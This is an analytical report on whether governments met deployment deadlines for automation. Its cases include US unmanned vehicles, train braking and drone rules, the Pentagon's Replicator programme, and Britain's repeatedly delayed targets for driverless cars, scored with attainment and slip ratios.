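# How well government deadlines for AI and automation deployment have been met

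## What counts as a deadline and how to tell whether it was met

In its Autumn Budget of 2017, the British government said it wanted "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator" on the country's roads by 2021. Transport Network's *UK adrift on self-driving car targets* reports that, after 2021 ended, the Department for Transport admitted that not even a trial of such a car had taken place.

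Governments have set dates like this one for driverless cars and buses, robots in homes and hospitals, online public services, and more recently AI in companies and schools. Officials use the dates to steer budgets, attract firms and give agencies something to plan for. Outsiders often read them as evidence of when a technology will arrive. The past record can help them judge which sorts of date governments tend to keep, how late the others run, and how likely a new date is to be met. The cases below come from the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Dubai, China, Germany, Denmark and the European Union.

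Officials, companies and journalists often disagree about whether a deadline was met, and most of their disagreements are about what a few words mean.

### What governments announce

A target is an amount of deployment that a government says it wants by a given date. In January 2026, Japan's cabinet set a target of 10,000 buses, taxis and trucks with automated driving in service in fiscal 2030, according to *自動運転の普及・拡大に関する取組* (2026), a presentation by the country's transport ministry (MLIT). A target may differ from what the government expects to happen, because ministers sometimes pick an ambitious date on purpose. A missed target therefore does not prove that anyone misjudged the technology.

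A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen. In August 2020, the British transport department thought that cars able to keep themselves in a motorway lane were likely to reach the market from spring 2021. The department was predicting what carmakers would do and made no promise of its own.

Some deadlines are legally binding. Germany's Online Access Act required federal, state and local authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022, according to IT-Planungsrat's *OZG Föderal Programmabschlussbericht* (2025), the closing report of one of the programmes set up to carry out the Act.

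Slogans lack an amount, a date, or both. In the same presentation, the Japanese ministry writes of the early arrival of an "automated driving society", but nobody could name the day such a society begins.

In practice the categories overlap. The British wording of 2017 expressed a wish, but by February 2021 the transport department was calling it a "commitment". The Japanese ministry has tied a subsidy to its target. Local governments that take the subsidy for driverless services must plan to run the whole route without a driver by fiscal 2027, and must repay part of the money if they fail. This report scores targets and legal duties, but not forecasts or slogans.

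### Levels, safety operators and fares

Whether a deadline for vehicles was met depends largely on what "driverless" or "self-driving" means. Governments commonly use the six-level scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The levels differ in how they divide the driving between the system and the person.

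| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions and can reach a safe stop without help | Rides as a passenger |
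| 5 | Does the same wherever a competent human could reasonably drive | Rides as a passenger |

A vehicle's automation level means little without the conditions it applies to, which can include particular streets, speeds, weather or times of day. A government that promises "Level 4 vehicles" without specifying where they will run has therefore promised very little. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, and a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem than they do.

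The scale has a second gap that matters for scoring, because the manufacturer assigns the level based on how the finished product should work. SAE International states that a test car designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. An official can therefore truthfully announce that Level 4 vehicles are on public roads even if every one of them has a person behind the wheel.

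A safety operator is someone on board who can take over. Whether one is present is easier to check than the automation level, and is a better sign of how far the developer and the regulator trust the machine. If a vehicle relies even occasionally on a remote person to take over when something fails, SAE International classes the system as Level 3. The term "self-driving" doesn't specify the level or whether a safety operator is present. SAE International advises against it because people use it for cars with no driver present, for cars whose occupant is not driving, and for cars in which the system does any part of the driving.

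Disputes also arise over what kind of operation counts as a service. California's rules distinguish operations by whether a driver is present and whether the company can charge for rides. In May 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport for hire, authorised two pilot programmes, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Companies could carry passengers in test vehicles, with a safety driver in one programme and without one in the other, but could not charge for the ride. In November 2020 the commission authorised two deployment programmes, again one with a driver and one without, in which companies could charge fares. It approved the first permit for paid rides without a driver in June 2022.

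A Californian promise of "driverless taxis" could have been met on several dates spread over four years, depending on whether it meant a trial, a free public ride or a paid service. A fare shows that the regulator has let the operator move beyond testing, but the car may still carry staff, as one of the two fare-paying programmes has a safety driver in every vehicle. The fare and the driver therefore need separate checks, and the wording of the promise determines which of them matters. A free ride with nobody at the wheel would meet a promise of "driverless cars on the road" but not one of "a commercial service".

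### From an online form to a digital service

The German Act also did not spell out what an authority had to provide for a service to count as "online", so the interior ministry (BMI) worked out a scale with the other federal ministries. BMI's *Digitalisierungsprogramm OZG Bund* (2019) describes the scale. At level 0, the authority's website has no information about the service. At level 1, it has information and perhaps a form to download and post. At level 2, software helps the applicant fill in the form, but the application still goes in on paper. Level 3 is the first at which a person can apply, send all the supporting documents, pay any fee and receive a binding decision electronically. At level 4, the authority also fetches documents that the administration already holds, so applicants don't have to supply them again.

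The ministries agreed that level 3 satisfied the law. They also allowed a service to stay below that level if full digitisation was impossible or would cost far more than it was worth.

Level 3 describes what the applicant sees, so an official may still print the application and process it by hand. A later amendment therefore went further, and BMI's *Reifegradmodell der Umsetzung des OZG-Änderungsgesetzes* (2025) extends the scale to level 7. The new level 4 covers preparation, such as analysing which steps a computer could do. Level 5 requires the whole process to run digitally from application to decision, and federal authorities must reach it for their main services by 2029. Level 6 adds automatic retrieval of existing records. At level 7 a computer makes the decision where the law leaves no room for discretion, though no statute currently requires authorities to reach this level.

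A government can pass level 3 on time and leave most of the office work unchanged. It can also pass with few users, because a duty to offer a service online does not require that people use it. Checking a target for the number of services offered takes different data from checking a target for the share of people who use them.

### The scoring rules

Each case uses the government's first published wording, since later versions tend to be weaker or harder to find. A year without a month counts as 31 December of that year, which gives the government the benefit of the doubt when a target says "by 2021". A fiscal year counts as its last day, so a deadline of fiscal 2027 in Japan falls on 31 March 2028. The record for each target needs the date of the announcement, the deadline, the amount promised and the amount achieved.

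Each target gets a strict and a lenient score where its wording allows both. The strict score uses the government's original wording, and the lenient score accepts its later or looser way of counting. The two can differ widely even for simple administrative tasks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included 21 requirements due within 90 days, and the White House reported all 21 as complete. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found public evidence that 11 were complete and another eight were in progress. The completion rate is therefore 100% by the White House's count, 90% if requirements in progress are included, and 52% if only confirmed completions count. The lowest figure is probably a little harsh, because agencies had security reasons for keeping some of the work private, but the highest relies entirely on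 the government's own report.

Two ratios put the results on a common scale:

attainment ratio = amount achieved at the deadline ÷ amount promised

slip ratio = time from announcement to achievement ÷ time from announcement to deadline

Suppose a government promises on 1 January 2019 to have 200 driverless buses by the end of 2022, four years later. At the deadline, 50 automated buses carry passengers, 30 of them with a safety operator on board. The attainment ratio is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25, if all 50 count, and 20 ÷ 200, or 0.10, if only the buses without an operator count. The whole fleet, including buses with an operator, reaches 200 at the end of 2024, six years after the promise, so the lenient slip ratio is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. At the end of 2025, the last date with figures, only 120 buses run without an operator. The strict target is still unmet after seven years, so the strict slip ratio is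 at least 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75.

Under the strict reading, the target in this example is still unmet, so only a minimum slip ratio is known. Statisticians call such an open case right-censored. Leaving open cases out of an average would make governments look more punctual than they are, because these cases include the longest delays.

Neither the attainment ratio nor the slip ratio is enough alone. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that three of 11 large independent US agencies had published their plans for complying with federal AI rules, or a statement that they used no AI, by the original deadline. That is an attainment ratio of 0.27, which looks like failure, but it doubled within weeks as three more agencies did the same. The slip ratio depends on the length of the promise, so a year's delay gives 2 on a one-year promise and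 only 1.1 on a ten-year promise.

The attainment ratio can also overstate progress when a government started close to its goal. Suppose 60% of firms already use a product and ministers want 80%. If the share rises to 64%, the ratio is 0.8, although only a fifth of the promised increase has happened. For targets of this kind, the record should also include the starting level.

### Threshold targets and diffusion targets

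Threshold targets are for putting into operation a technology that is not yet in ordinary use anywhere, or not yet legal in the country concerned. Britain's target for driverless cars was one. Diffusion targets are for spreading something people can already buy or use, such as getting an existing driver-assistance system into a certain share of new cars.

A diffusion target has usually been partly met by its deadline, and the attainment ratio describes that result well. With a threshold target, the amount achieved by the deadline is often zero, in which case the slip ratio is more informative. The classification has to reflect conditions when the target was announced, because anyone who classifies targets afterwards will be tempted to call the successes easy.

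### Earlier counts and the choice of cases

A general web search found no earlier count of government deployment deadlines across countries. The closest is a newspaper's audit of Made in China 2025, the ten-year industrial plan Beijing launched in 2015. The South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025* compiled more than 260 goals in ten fields from official books and other sources. In 2024, before the deadline, the newspaper judged more than 86% of the goals achieved, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Most targets of 'Made in China 2025' plan achieved*. It found that some goals had been far exceeded. For example, the plan called for annual sales of 3 million electric vehicles by 2025, and Chinese carmakers sold close to 10 million in 2023, an attainment ratio above 3.

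That is a much better record than Britain's driverless cars would suggest, but it depends heavily on who does the scoring. CKGSB's *Made in China 2025*, a Beijing business school's article looking back on the full decade, quotes an expert who put the share of goals met at 60–70%. This estimate is lower than the earlier one, so the extra time cannot explain the gap; the two must use different lists of goals or different standards for success. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the US Chamber of Commerce presented, measured outcomes such as China's dependence on imports rather than the share of goals met.

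The Chinese goals also mix deployment with inventions and manufacturing capacity, which makes the 86% a poor base rate for deployment dates. The unmet goals include advanced chip lithography, intercontinental airliners and a satellite internet network, none of which Chinese industry had yet made work. This fits the idea that threshold targets are harder to meet, but China also landed a spacecraft on Mars and built a space station under the same plan, so the pattern is inconsistent.

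Reviews of American AI policy use an even looser standard, "progress", which very few plans fail to meet. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, for example, reports progress on a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations.

We found no existing list of government deadlines for AI and automation, so we chose cases with a clear date, a documented promise and enough public evidence to judge the result. They are not a random sample. Searches find famous failures first, because a missed date for driverless cars stays in the news for years and an online tax form that opens on schedule gets no coverage. Official records can also disappear. After the trade war with the United States began, the Chinese government stopped discussing Made in China 2025 in public, and many documents about it disappeared from its websites. We deliberately included targets that governments met to offset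 the bias towards failures. This makes comparisons between kinds of target fairer, but the overall share of successes partly reflects our selection, so it is not an estimate of the success rate of official deadlines in general.

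## United States: unmanned combat vehicles, automatic train braking and civil drones

The consequences of missing American deadlines have varied widely. In 2000, Congress set the armed forces a goal for unmanned combat vehicles, with no penalty for missing it. In 2008, it ordered railways to install automatic braking, and a regulator could fine those that failed. In 2012, it legally required the aviation regulator to open American airspace to civil drones, but nobody could fine the regulator. In 2023, the Pentagon promised to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years and was accountable mainly to itself. Only the railways have clearly delivered everything asked of them, and they finished five years after the original deadline.

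### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

Section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that a third of operational ground combat vehicles would be unmanned by 2015 (U.S. Congress, *HR 5408*). A parallel goal was for a third of the deep-strike aircraft fleet to be unmanned by 2010. The act became law on 30 October 2000, according to *Bill Summary & Status for the 106th Congress*.

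Allowing "remotely controlled" vehicles made the goal easier than it sounds. A tank that a soldier steered by radio would have counted, so the armed forces did not need vehicles that could drive themselves. But the vehicles had to be "operational", so prototypes would not count. On a strict reading, bomb-disposal robots would not count either, since they are not combat vehicles.

Later accounts misstated the goal. In 2002, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, wrote that Congress had "mandated" that one in three future Army combat systems be unmanned. In 2020, FedScoop described a goal of 30% of all Army vehicles without a driver. Section 220 was weaker than the council's version and narrower than FedScoop's. Its firm requirement was that the Pentagon report to Congress by 31 January 2001 on its joint demonstration programmes with DARPA, the Pentagon's research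 agency, giving a schedule and the funding needed for each. Congress could therefore check that plans existed, but it set no interim target for the number of ground vehicles.

At the Army's request, the National Research Council assessed whether unmanned ground vehicle technology would be ready for the Army's next generation of equipment, which might need it as early as 2010. The Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found it "unclear" whether development could keep up. Engineers had needed more than 40 years to produce rudimentary unmanned aircraft, which operate in a much simpler environment than ground vehicles do.

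Soldiers already used small remote-controlled robots for jobs such as clearing mines. The main weakness was perception, the sensors and software a vehicle uses to identify what is around it. The Council judged that perception technology was not yet good enough for vehicles to drive usefully across country at military speeds in combat. Engineers also had no standard way to measure its performance, so they could not tell which software was best or what to improve first.

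The Army also had not decided what it wanted the vehicles to do, so the Council's committee had to invent four example systems, ranging from a remote-controlled robot for searching buildings to a team of armed vehicles that hunted targets together. The committee estimated when each could be ready, but called its dates optimistic because they assumed that developers would close every technical gap on time. It expected that combining the finished parts into a working vehicle would be the hardest technical step.

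The Army's main programme for unmanned vehicles was Future Combat Systems, a set of 18 crewed and uncrewed systems linked by a shared network. The Army planned to have the first equipped unit ready in 2011 and the entire force converted by 2032 (Feickert, 2011, *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle and Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team Programs*). Even on schedule, the programme would probably have missed the 2015 goal, because most of the force would not yet have been equipped.

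The programme ran late and over budget. In 2006, Congress's auditors estimated its cost at $160.7 billion, 76% above the Army's first estimate, and a Pentagon cost group put the total, including operations, above $300 billion. Two years later, the auditors found the programme halfway through its development phase but still relying on immature technologies. In April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a restructuring and recommended cancelling the crewed vehicles, partly because their design did not reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan.

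Some of the unmanned equipment survived in a smaller programme for infantry brigades. Its first package, which included a small ground robot, performed poorly and unreliably in a September 2009 test. The Pentagon cancelled that programme too in February 2011, but allowed limited development of the robot to continue.

Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, eventually conceded that the service would fall well short of the goal. She called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. The Army had found unmanned vehicles useful for certain missions, such as neutralising roadside bombs. In 2020, the Army's chief of staff told senators that the service was still "aggressively pursuing" unmanned vehicles to work alongside crewed ones, according to FedScoop. By then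 almost 20 years had passed since the goal was set, compared with the just over 15 years originally allowed, which gives a slip ratio of at least 1.3.

The goal did influence research. In the defence act for fiscal 2003, Congress allowed defence agencies to award cash prizes for technical achievements. DARPA used this power to create the Grand Challenge, a contest for self-driving ground vehicles. DARPA's *Congressional Mandate* cites the one-third goal as a reason for choosing ground vehicles for the first contest. The contest required more autonomy than section 220, which a remote-controlled vehicle would have satisfied. An attainment ratio does not include this kind of effect, and a forecaster who wants to know when vehicles will be in service should not include it either.

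### Automatic braking on the railways

Positive train control stops a train automatically if the crew fails to. It is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and movements into work zones or through wrongly set switches. It automates only this safety function, and the crew stays on board and drives as before.

The Rail Safety Improvement Act of October 2008 required automatic train braking by 31 December 2015 on main lines with regular passenger service, and on the largest freight railroads' main lines where traffic was heavy and included certain hazardous materials. Besides buying and installing equipment, railroads had to make their systems work together, because they often run trains on one another's tracks. One company's locomotive had to communicate with the system on another company's line and obey it.

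On 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline, a new act moved it to the end of 2018. The Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation* sets out how a railroad could then gain up to two more years. To qualify, a railroad had to install all its hardware, acquire the radio spectrum it needed and train the staff working wherever the system was in use or under test, all by the end of 2018. By then, Amtrak, the national passenger operator, and the largest freight railroads also had to have the system running, or in approved trials on working lines, across more than half of their required territories or route miles. Smaller railroads generally had to have begun a trial on at least one stretch. Each applicant had to submit a schedule ending no later than 31 December 2020 and certify in writing that it would comply.

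The figures below come from the department's statement and from the announcement of completion by the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the safety regulator.

| Date | Legal position | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2016 | Six to nine months after the original deadline | 20% of freight and 13% of passenger track segments complete |
| Third quarter of 2018 | Shortly before the extended deadline | 94% of freight and 77% of passenger track segments complete |
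| 31 December 2018 | Extended deadline | 4 of 41 railroads finished; system operating on 71% of required route miles |
| 29 December 2020 | Two days before the final deadline | System operating on all 57,536 required route miles |

The railroads took 12.2 years to finish a job that Congress had originally given them 7.2 years to do, a slip ratio of 1.7. They still finished two days before the statutory deadline in force in 2020, so the regulator could truthfully announce that they had met it, and anyone who checked only that deadline would have recorded a success.

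The result at the end of 2018 also depends on the unit, with an attainment ratio of 0.10 for railroads and 0.71 for route miles. The two differ because a railroad counted as finished only when every train on its required lines ran under the system, including other companies' trains. The largest freight railroads had the system working on most of their mileage and were waiting mainly for those companies. Route miles better indicate how much protection passengers and crews had by then, but the law required each railroad to implement the system fully.

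The threat of fines did not make railroads meet the deadline, and such a threat is hard to believe when almost every company would be fined. The 2016 figures suggest that, without the new act, most railroads would have been breaking the law from 1 January of that year. Congress moved the date rather than let the regulator penalise nearly the whole industry.

The second extension was harder to abuse. Each railroad had to qualify for it separately, so the regulator could punish one that had done little without shutting down or fining the rest. Railroads also had to meet conditions an inspector could check by counting, such as installed hardware and trained employees, well before the whole system had to work. The share of freight track segments completed rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2016 to 94% in the third quarter of 2018.

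The conditions probably contributed to that rise, but officials were also pushing in other ways. The head of the Federal Railroad Administration met the leaders and technical teams of all 41 railroads in early 2018, and the agency's staff then met the main suppliers. The Department of Transportation provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans over the life of the project. Large installation projects also tend to finish many segments near the end, after years of design and testing, so the figures might have climbed steeply even under weaker conditions.

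A longer comparison gives better evidence that the legal duty mattered, though it seems to have influenced whether the railroads finished more than when. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make railroads follow its advice, first recommended this kind of protection about half a century before completion, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020). After nearly four decades of recommendations, some of the lines that the 2008 law covered still lacked it. Under the law, all of them had it within 12 years. Cheaper computers and better radio links must have helped. Still, railroads had little commercial reason to finish the last and most awkward lines, and they did so under a legal duty that Congress had postponed but never dropped.

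### Civil drones by September 2015

Congress again imposed a legal duty in the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of February 2012, this time on the regulator. The act required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to integrate civil drones safely into the national airspace by 30 September 2015.

By February 2014, the FAA had concluded that it would miss the date. In June, *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an independent audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, attributed the delay to drones' limited ability to detect and avoid other aircraft and to the FAA's lack of a regulatory framework for integrating them. AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, reported that after years of work with industry experts, the FAA had not agreed on standards for avoiding collisions or for keeping a reliable link between a drone and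 its operator. The FAA was also going to miss an interim deadline of August 2014 for issuing a drone rule.

The Associated Press' *FAA won't meet 2015 deadline for drone regulations, report says* (2014) adds that the agency had not set standards for certifying drone designs as safe. Air traffic controllers also needed training, procedures and automated tools. In December 2014, the Office of Inspector General (2014) told a House committee that the FAA should speed up its rules, particularly those for small drones.

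According to a passage of the audit that Fox News quotes, it was certain that the FAA would "accommodate" drones at limited locations, but uncertain when or whether full integration would happen. Accommodation means making room for particular flights under special arrangements, whereas integration means that drones can routinely use the same airspace as other aircraft.

The FAA's general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016, 11 months after the deadline. It let certified operators fly without asking permission for each job, but its standard terms required them to keep the drone in sight. Keeping it in sight avoided much of the problem that had delayed the agency, because a person on the ground could watch for other aircraft instead of the drone having to do so. If the 2016 rule counts as integration, the slip ratio is about 1.25.

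A strict reading would require routine flights beyond the operator's sight, since long-distance delivery and the inspection of pipelines or power lines depend on them. The FAA allowed such flights case by case and did not propose a general rule until August 2025, almost ten years after the deadline, so the slip ratio under this reading is at least 3.7.

The FAA did worse than the railroads on the strict reading, even though Congress had bound both by law. One reason is that Congress could do little to penalise its own regulator beyond audits and critical hearings. Germany's duty to put public services online likewise carried no sanctions. The drone deadline also lacked a good unit of measurement. The rail regulator could report the share of required route miles with train control in operation, but nobody could say what percentage of "integration" the FAA had reached.

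The FAA's duty to prevent midair collisions also gave it a reason to delay, because officials there would expect far more blame for a drone hitting an airliner than for a late rule. A fine would not have supplied the missing technical standards, and it might have encouraged the agency to issue a weaker rule sooner and call it "integration".

### Thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025

On 28 August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to buy large numbers of unmanned systems quickly. The Department of Defense (2024) gave its goal as fielding "multiple thousands" of "attritable autonomous" systems by August 2025. "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing some. Congress had not set the date, and the department would face no penalty for missing it.

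The Pentagon seems to have fielded hundreds of drones by the deadline, though The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified. The best public evidence comes from T.S. Allen, who ran the programme's first phase until a couple of months before the deadline. In the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), the transcript of a panel that August, he said the team had delivered hundreds of drones by then and had thousands more on contract. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former official who put the number fielded by summer 2025 only in the hundreds. This is probably the same testimony, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

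If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the attainment ratio was below 0.5 and could have been 0.1 or less. Allen nevertheless called the result "sort of mission accomplished", counting the drones on order as well as those delivered. That is a lenient reading, because the original goal was to field the systems, and drones on order have not been fielded. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that the Pentagon declined to give figures and spoke instead of a "successful transition" of the systems to the armed services.

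Replicator had a much easier technical task than section 220 because several of the products already existed. One was the Switchblade 600, a flying munition that can wait above a target area before attacking. But makers of such products had small production lines. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy director of the unit that ran Replicator, recalled at the same event that Switchblade output had still been in single digits. Kumar did not think the overall budget was the constraint. The team had also backed some new products and manufacturers, knowing that these might not reach large numbers within two years.

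In October 2023, less than two months after Replicator's launch, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House committee that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not meet such timelines except in very limited circumstances. Replicator was largely a diffusion target, and such targets for goods still depend on how fast factories can expand. Two years left little time to select suppliers and write contracts before production could grow.

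A successor, the Drone Dominance Program, has bought far more drones but has also fallen behind schedule. After its first competition ended in March 2026, it ordered small attack drones from 11 companies, with a target of receiving half within 2.5 months and the rest within 4.5. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reports that more than five months later the companies had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60%. Only three of the 11 had completed their orders, and officials had yet to accept some of the delivered drones after inspection. Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, since the law bars the military from using cheap Chinese components.

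These deliveries would be enough to reach "multiple thousands" within three years of Hicks's announcement, which gives a slip ratio of 1.5 or slightly less. But they should count only on a lenient reading, because they belong to a different programme and this type of drone may not qualify as autonomous, since a pilot normally flies it through a camera feed.

The new programme has a much larger target of more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the first competition led to orders for about 30,000, somewhat more than the delivery tracker showed in August, and that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 after the second. That leaves more than 110,000 to order. Harper expects the third competition about six months after the second and the final one about six months later, in roughly the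 autumn of 2027. If the final round followed the first round's delivery schedule, which most suppliers missed, the last drones would arrive in early 2028. The Pentagon could still sign all the contracts by the end of 2027, but it would need a faster final round to have all the drones by then.

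## Britain and South Korea: driverless cars by a moving date

Since 2017, British ministers have moved their date for driverless cars from 2021 to 2025, then to 2026 and then to 2027. They needed only a new announcement each time, whereas Congress had to pass a new act to give American railways more time. South Korea's transport ministry changed its rules in time for its first date, but the country's largest carmaker had no car ready to sell under them.

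### Six British announcements

The Budget of November 2017 set 2021 as the target date for driverless cars and promised rules for testing them without a safety operator. In February 2021, about ten months before the deadline, the Department for Transport was still developing a process for such tests but described itself as "on track to meet its commitment", Transport Network reports.

Two months later, the department said the first vehicles with a much simpler self-driving product, an automated lane-keeping system, "could be on UK roads by the end of this year". Such a system drives a car within a single lane and hands control back to the driver when necessary, which makes it Level 3. No such vehicles were on UK roads by the end of that year, although Germany's motor transport authority approved a Mercedes system that December under an international regulation that Britain had also adopted.

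In August 2022, the British government published a plan for a wider rollout of self-driving vehicles by 2025, which depended on a new law. Ministers did not introduce the bill until November 2023. It became the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, when they hoped to see cars without safety drivers on the roads "as soon as 2026". A year later, after a change of government, the Department for Transport put full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*. Within a month, the department announced an earlier date of spring 2026 for small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver, in its press release *Driving Innovation* (10 June 2025).

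The table shows how long people still had to wait at each announcement, counting to the last day of the period named.

| Announced | What the government wanted or expected | Date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Cars without a human operator on the roads | 2021 | 4.1 years |
| April 2021 | Lane-keeping systems on the roads | End of 2021 | 0.7 years |
| August 2022 | Wider rollout of self-driving vehicles | 2025 | 3.4 years |
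| May 2024 | Cars without safety drivers on the roads | "As soon as 2026" | 2.6 years |
| May 2025 | The Act fully in force | Second half of 2027 | 2.6 years |
| June 2025 | Small commercial pilots without a safety driver | Spring 2026 | 1.0 year |

Leaving aside the smaller promises about lane-keeping systems and pilots, the main date moved back six years, from the end of 2021 to the end of 2027, in the seven and a half years between the first announcement and May 2025. On average, the promised cars came only about ten weeks closer with each year that passed. Between May 2024 and May 2025 they came no closer, if "as soon as 2026" meant the end of that year. If it meant January, the wait grew by almost a year.

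The main date has not changed since then. Official guidance from March 2026 still gave the second half of 2027, which was about a year away by December 2026. The shorter wait is not strong evidence of progress, because the department also stood by its 2021 date with less than a year to go. A better reason for confidence is that part of the Act is now in force, whereas in early 2021 the government had not drafted a bill.

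The target also changed from getting cars on the road, as promised in 2017, to bringing a law into effect in 2027. The government largely controls when the law takes effect, which should make the new date easier to meet. Companies will then still need approval before they can run a full service, so the cars could be late even if the law is on time.

### Supervised taxis in London

Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. In *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) counted 12 of these cars, all with a person in the driver's seat, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

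The law required that person to be there. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the ordinary category for pre-booked minicabs. Under that licence, a driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey. Popa therefore calls the reason for the driver legal rather than technical, but the legal requirement does not show whether the car could have managed without one.

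Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a different permit that allows services with nobody at the wheel. By early September, no operator had finished the first stage of that process in London. Uber's head of autonomous mobility said the process was "still playing out", according to the Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026), and it was unclear how long it would take.

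Little had changed by 1 November. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that Uber and Wayve's rides were still supervised and that TfL had cleared modifications for trials of up to 15 cars. The Chinese company Baidu and the taxi app Freenow were testing in the borough of Brent with safety operators. They expected to offer public rides in 2027 but had not said whether anyone would be at the wheel. No other British city was ahead of London. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe.

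On the strict reading, the 2017 target has still not been met. The government allowed just over four years, and nearly nine have passed, so the slip ratio is at least about 2.2. If the first driverless cars arrive in the second half of 2027, the final ratio will be between 2.3 and 2.5. A lenient reading that allowed a safety driver would not be sensible, because supervised trials began in January 2015 and the target would have been met before the government set it.

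The promise of pilots from spring 2026 is harder to score because the press release worded it in several ways. Pilots were "set to start" in spring, firms "will be able to" run them, and driverless cars "could be available" to book. The government opened the permit scheme in spring, so it kept the promise on a lenient reading, where firms only had to be able to apply. On a strict reading, where a pilot has to run without a safety driver, the target is still open, with a slip ratio of at least 1.4.

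The word "could" makes the lane-keeping date a forecast rather than a target. If it counts as a target, its slip ratio is already above 8, because the department said in June 2025 that nobody would be able to buy a private self-driving car until the Act was fully in force. The ratio is so high mainly because the original wait was only eight months.

### Why the law took longer than the trials

Companies could run supervised trials without any new law. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the transport department to the London Assembly, sets out the conditions. The vehicle must be roadworthy and insured, and a person with the right driving licence must be ready to take control from inside or outside it. Legally this is still ordinary driving, and that person is responsible for the vehicle as any driver would be.

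Without a driver, much of traffic law has nobody to apply to. Parliament had to decide who is responsible if the car speeds or hits someone, who deals with a breakdown, and whether a passenger could ever be to blame. Taxi law had a similar gap. The Law Commissions, which advise the government on legal reform, concluded that the existing licences were ill-suited to driverless vehicles. For example, a car club and a minicab firm become harder to tell apart once a hired car can drive its customer.

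The Act makes companies responsible. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, describes three roles. One company, probably the developer or manufacturer, must ensure that the vehicle keeps meeting the self-driving standard. If the driving seat is empty, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. The permit holder is responsible for the passenger service. One company may fill all three roles.

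Most of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* needed further rules before anyone could use it. In August 2024, its official text still marked the part on permits as containing provisions not yet in force. Ministers chose to fast-track this part. The government consulted on the permit rules from July to September 2025 and received 169 responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). It put the regulations before Parliament in April 2026, and they took effect three weeks later, almost two years after the Act became law.

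Two large pieces were still missing in late 2026. The first was the safety standard. The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as competent and careful human drivers, and a Statement of Safety Principles will set out what that means for obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. In September 2026, the government was still consulting on a draft of the statement. ITS UK, an industry association, supported the draft as a sound basis for regulation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), so industry objections to the content do not seem to be causing the delay.

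The second was the full authorisation scheme, under which the government will approve vehicles and the companies responsible for them. For the pilots, officials are instead using an older law, a 2018 act that created a list of self-driving vehicles. The government adds a vehicle to the list if the Vehicle Certification Agency finds that it can safely drive itself. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) then handles the permit for the service.

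A taxi service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL. The authority has six weeks to answer, and if it doesn't, it is treated as having consented. If it refuses with written reasons, the application ends, and the Act gives no specific right of appeal. However, the six weeks begin only when the DVSA sends a formal request, and the guidance encourages companies to talk to the authority first, with no time limit on those talks.

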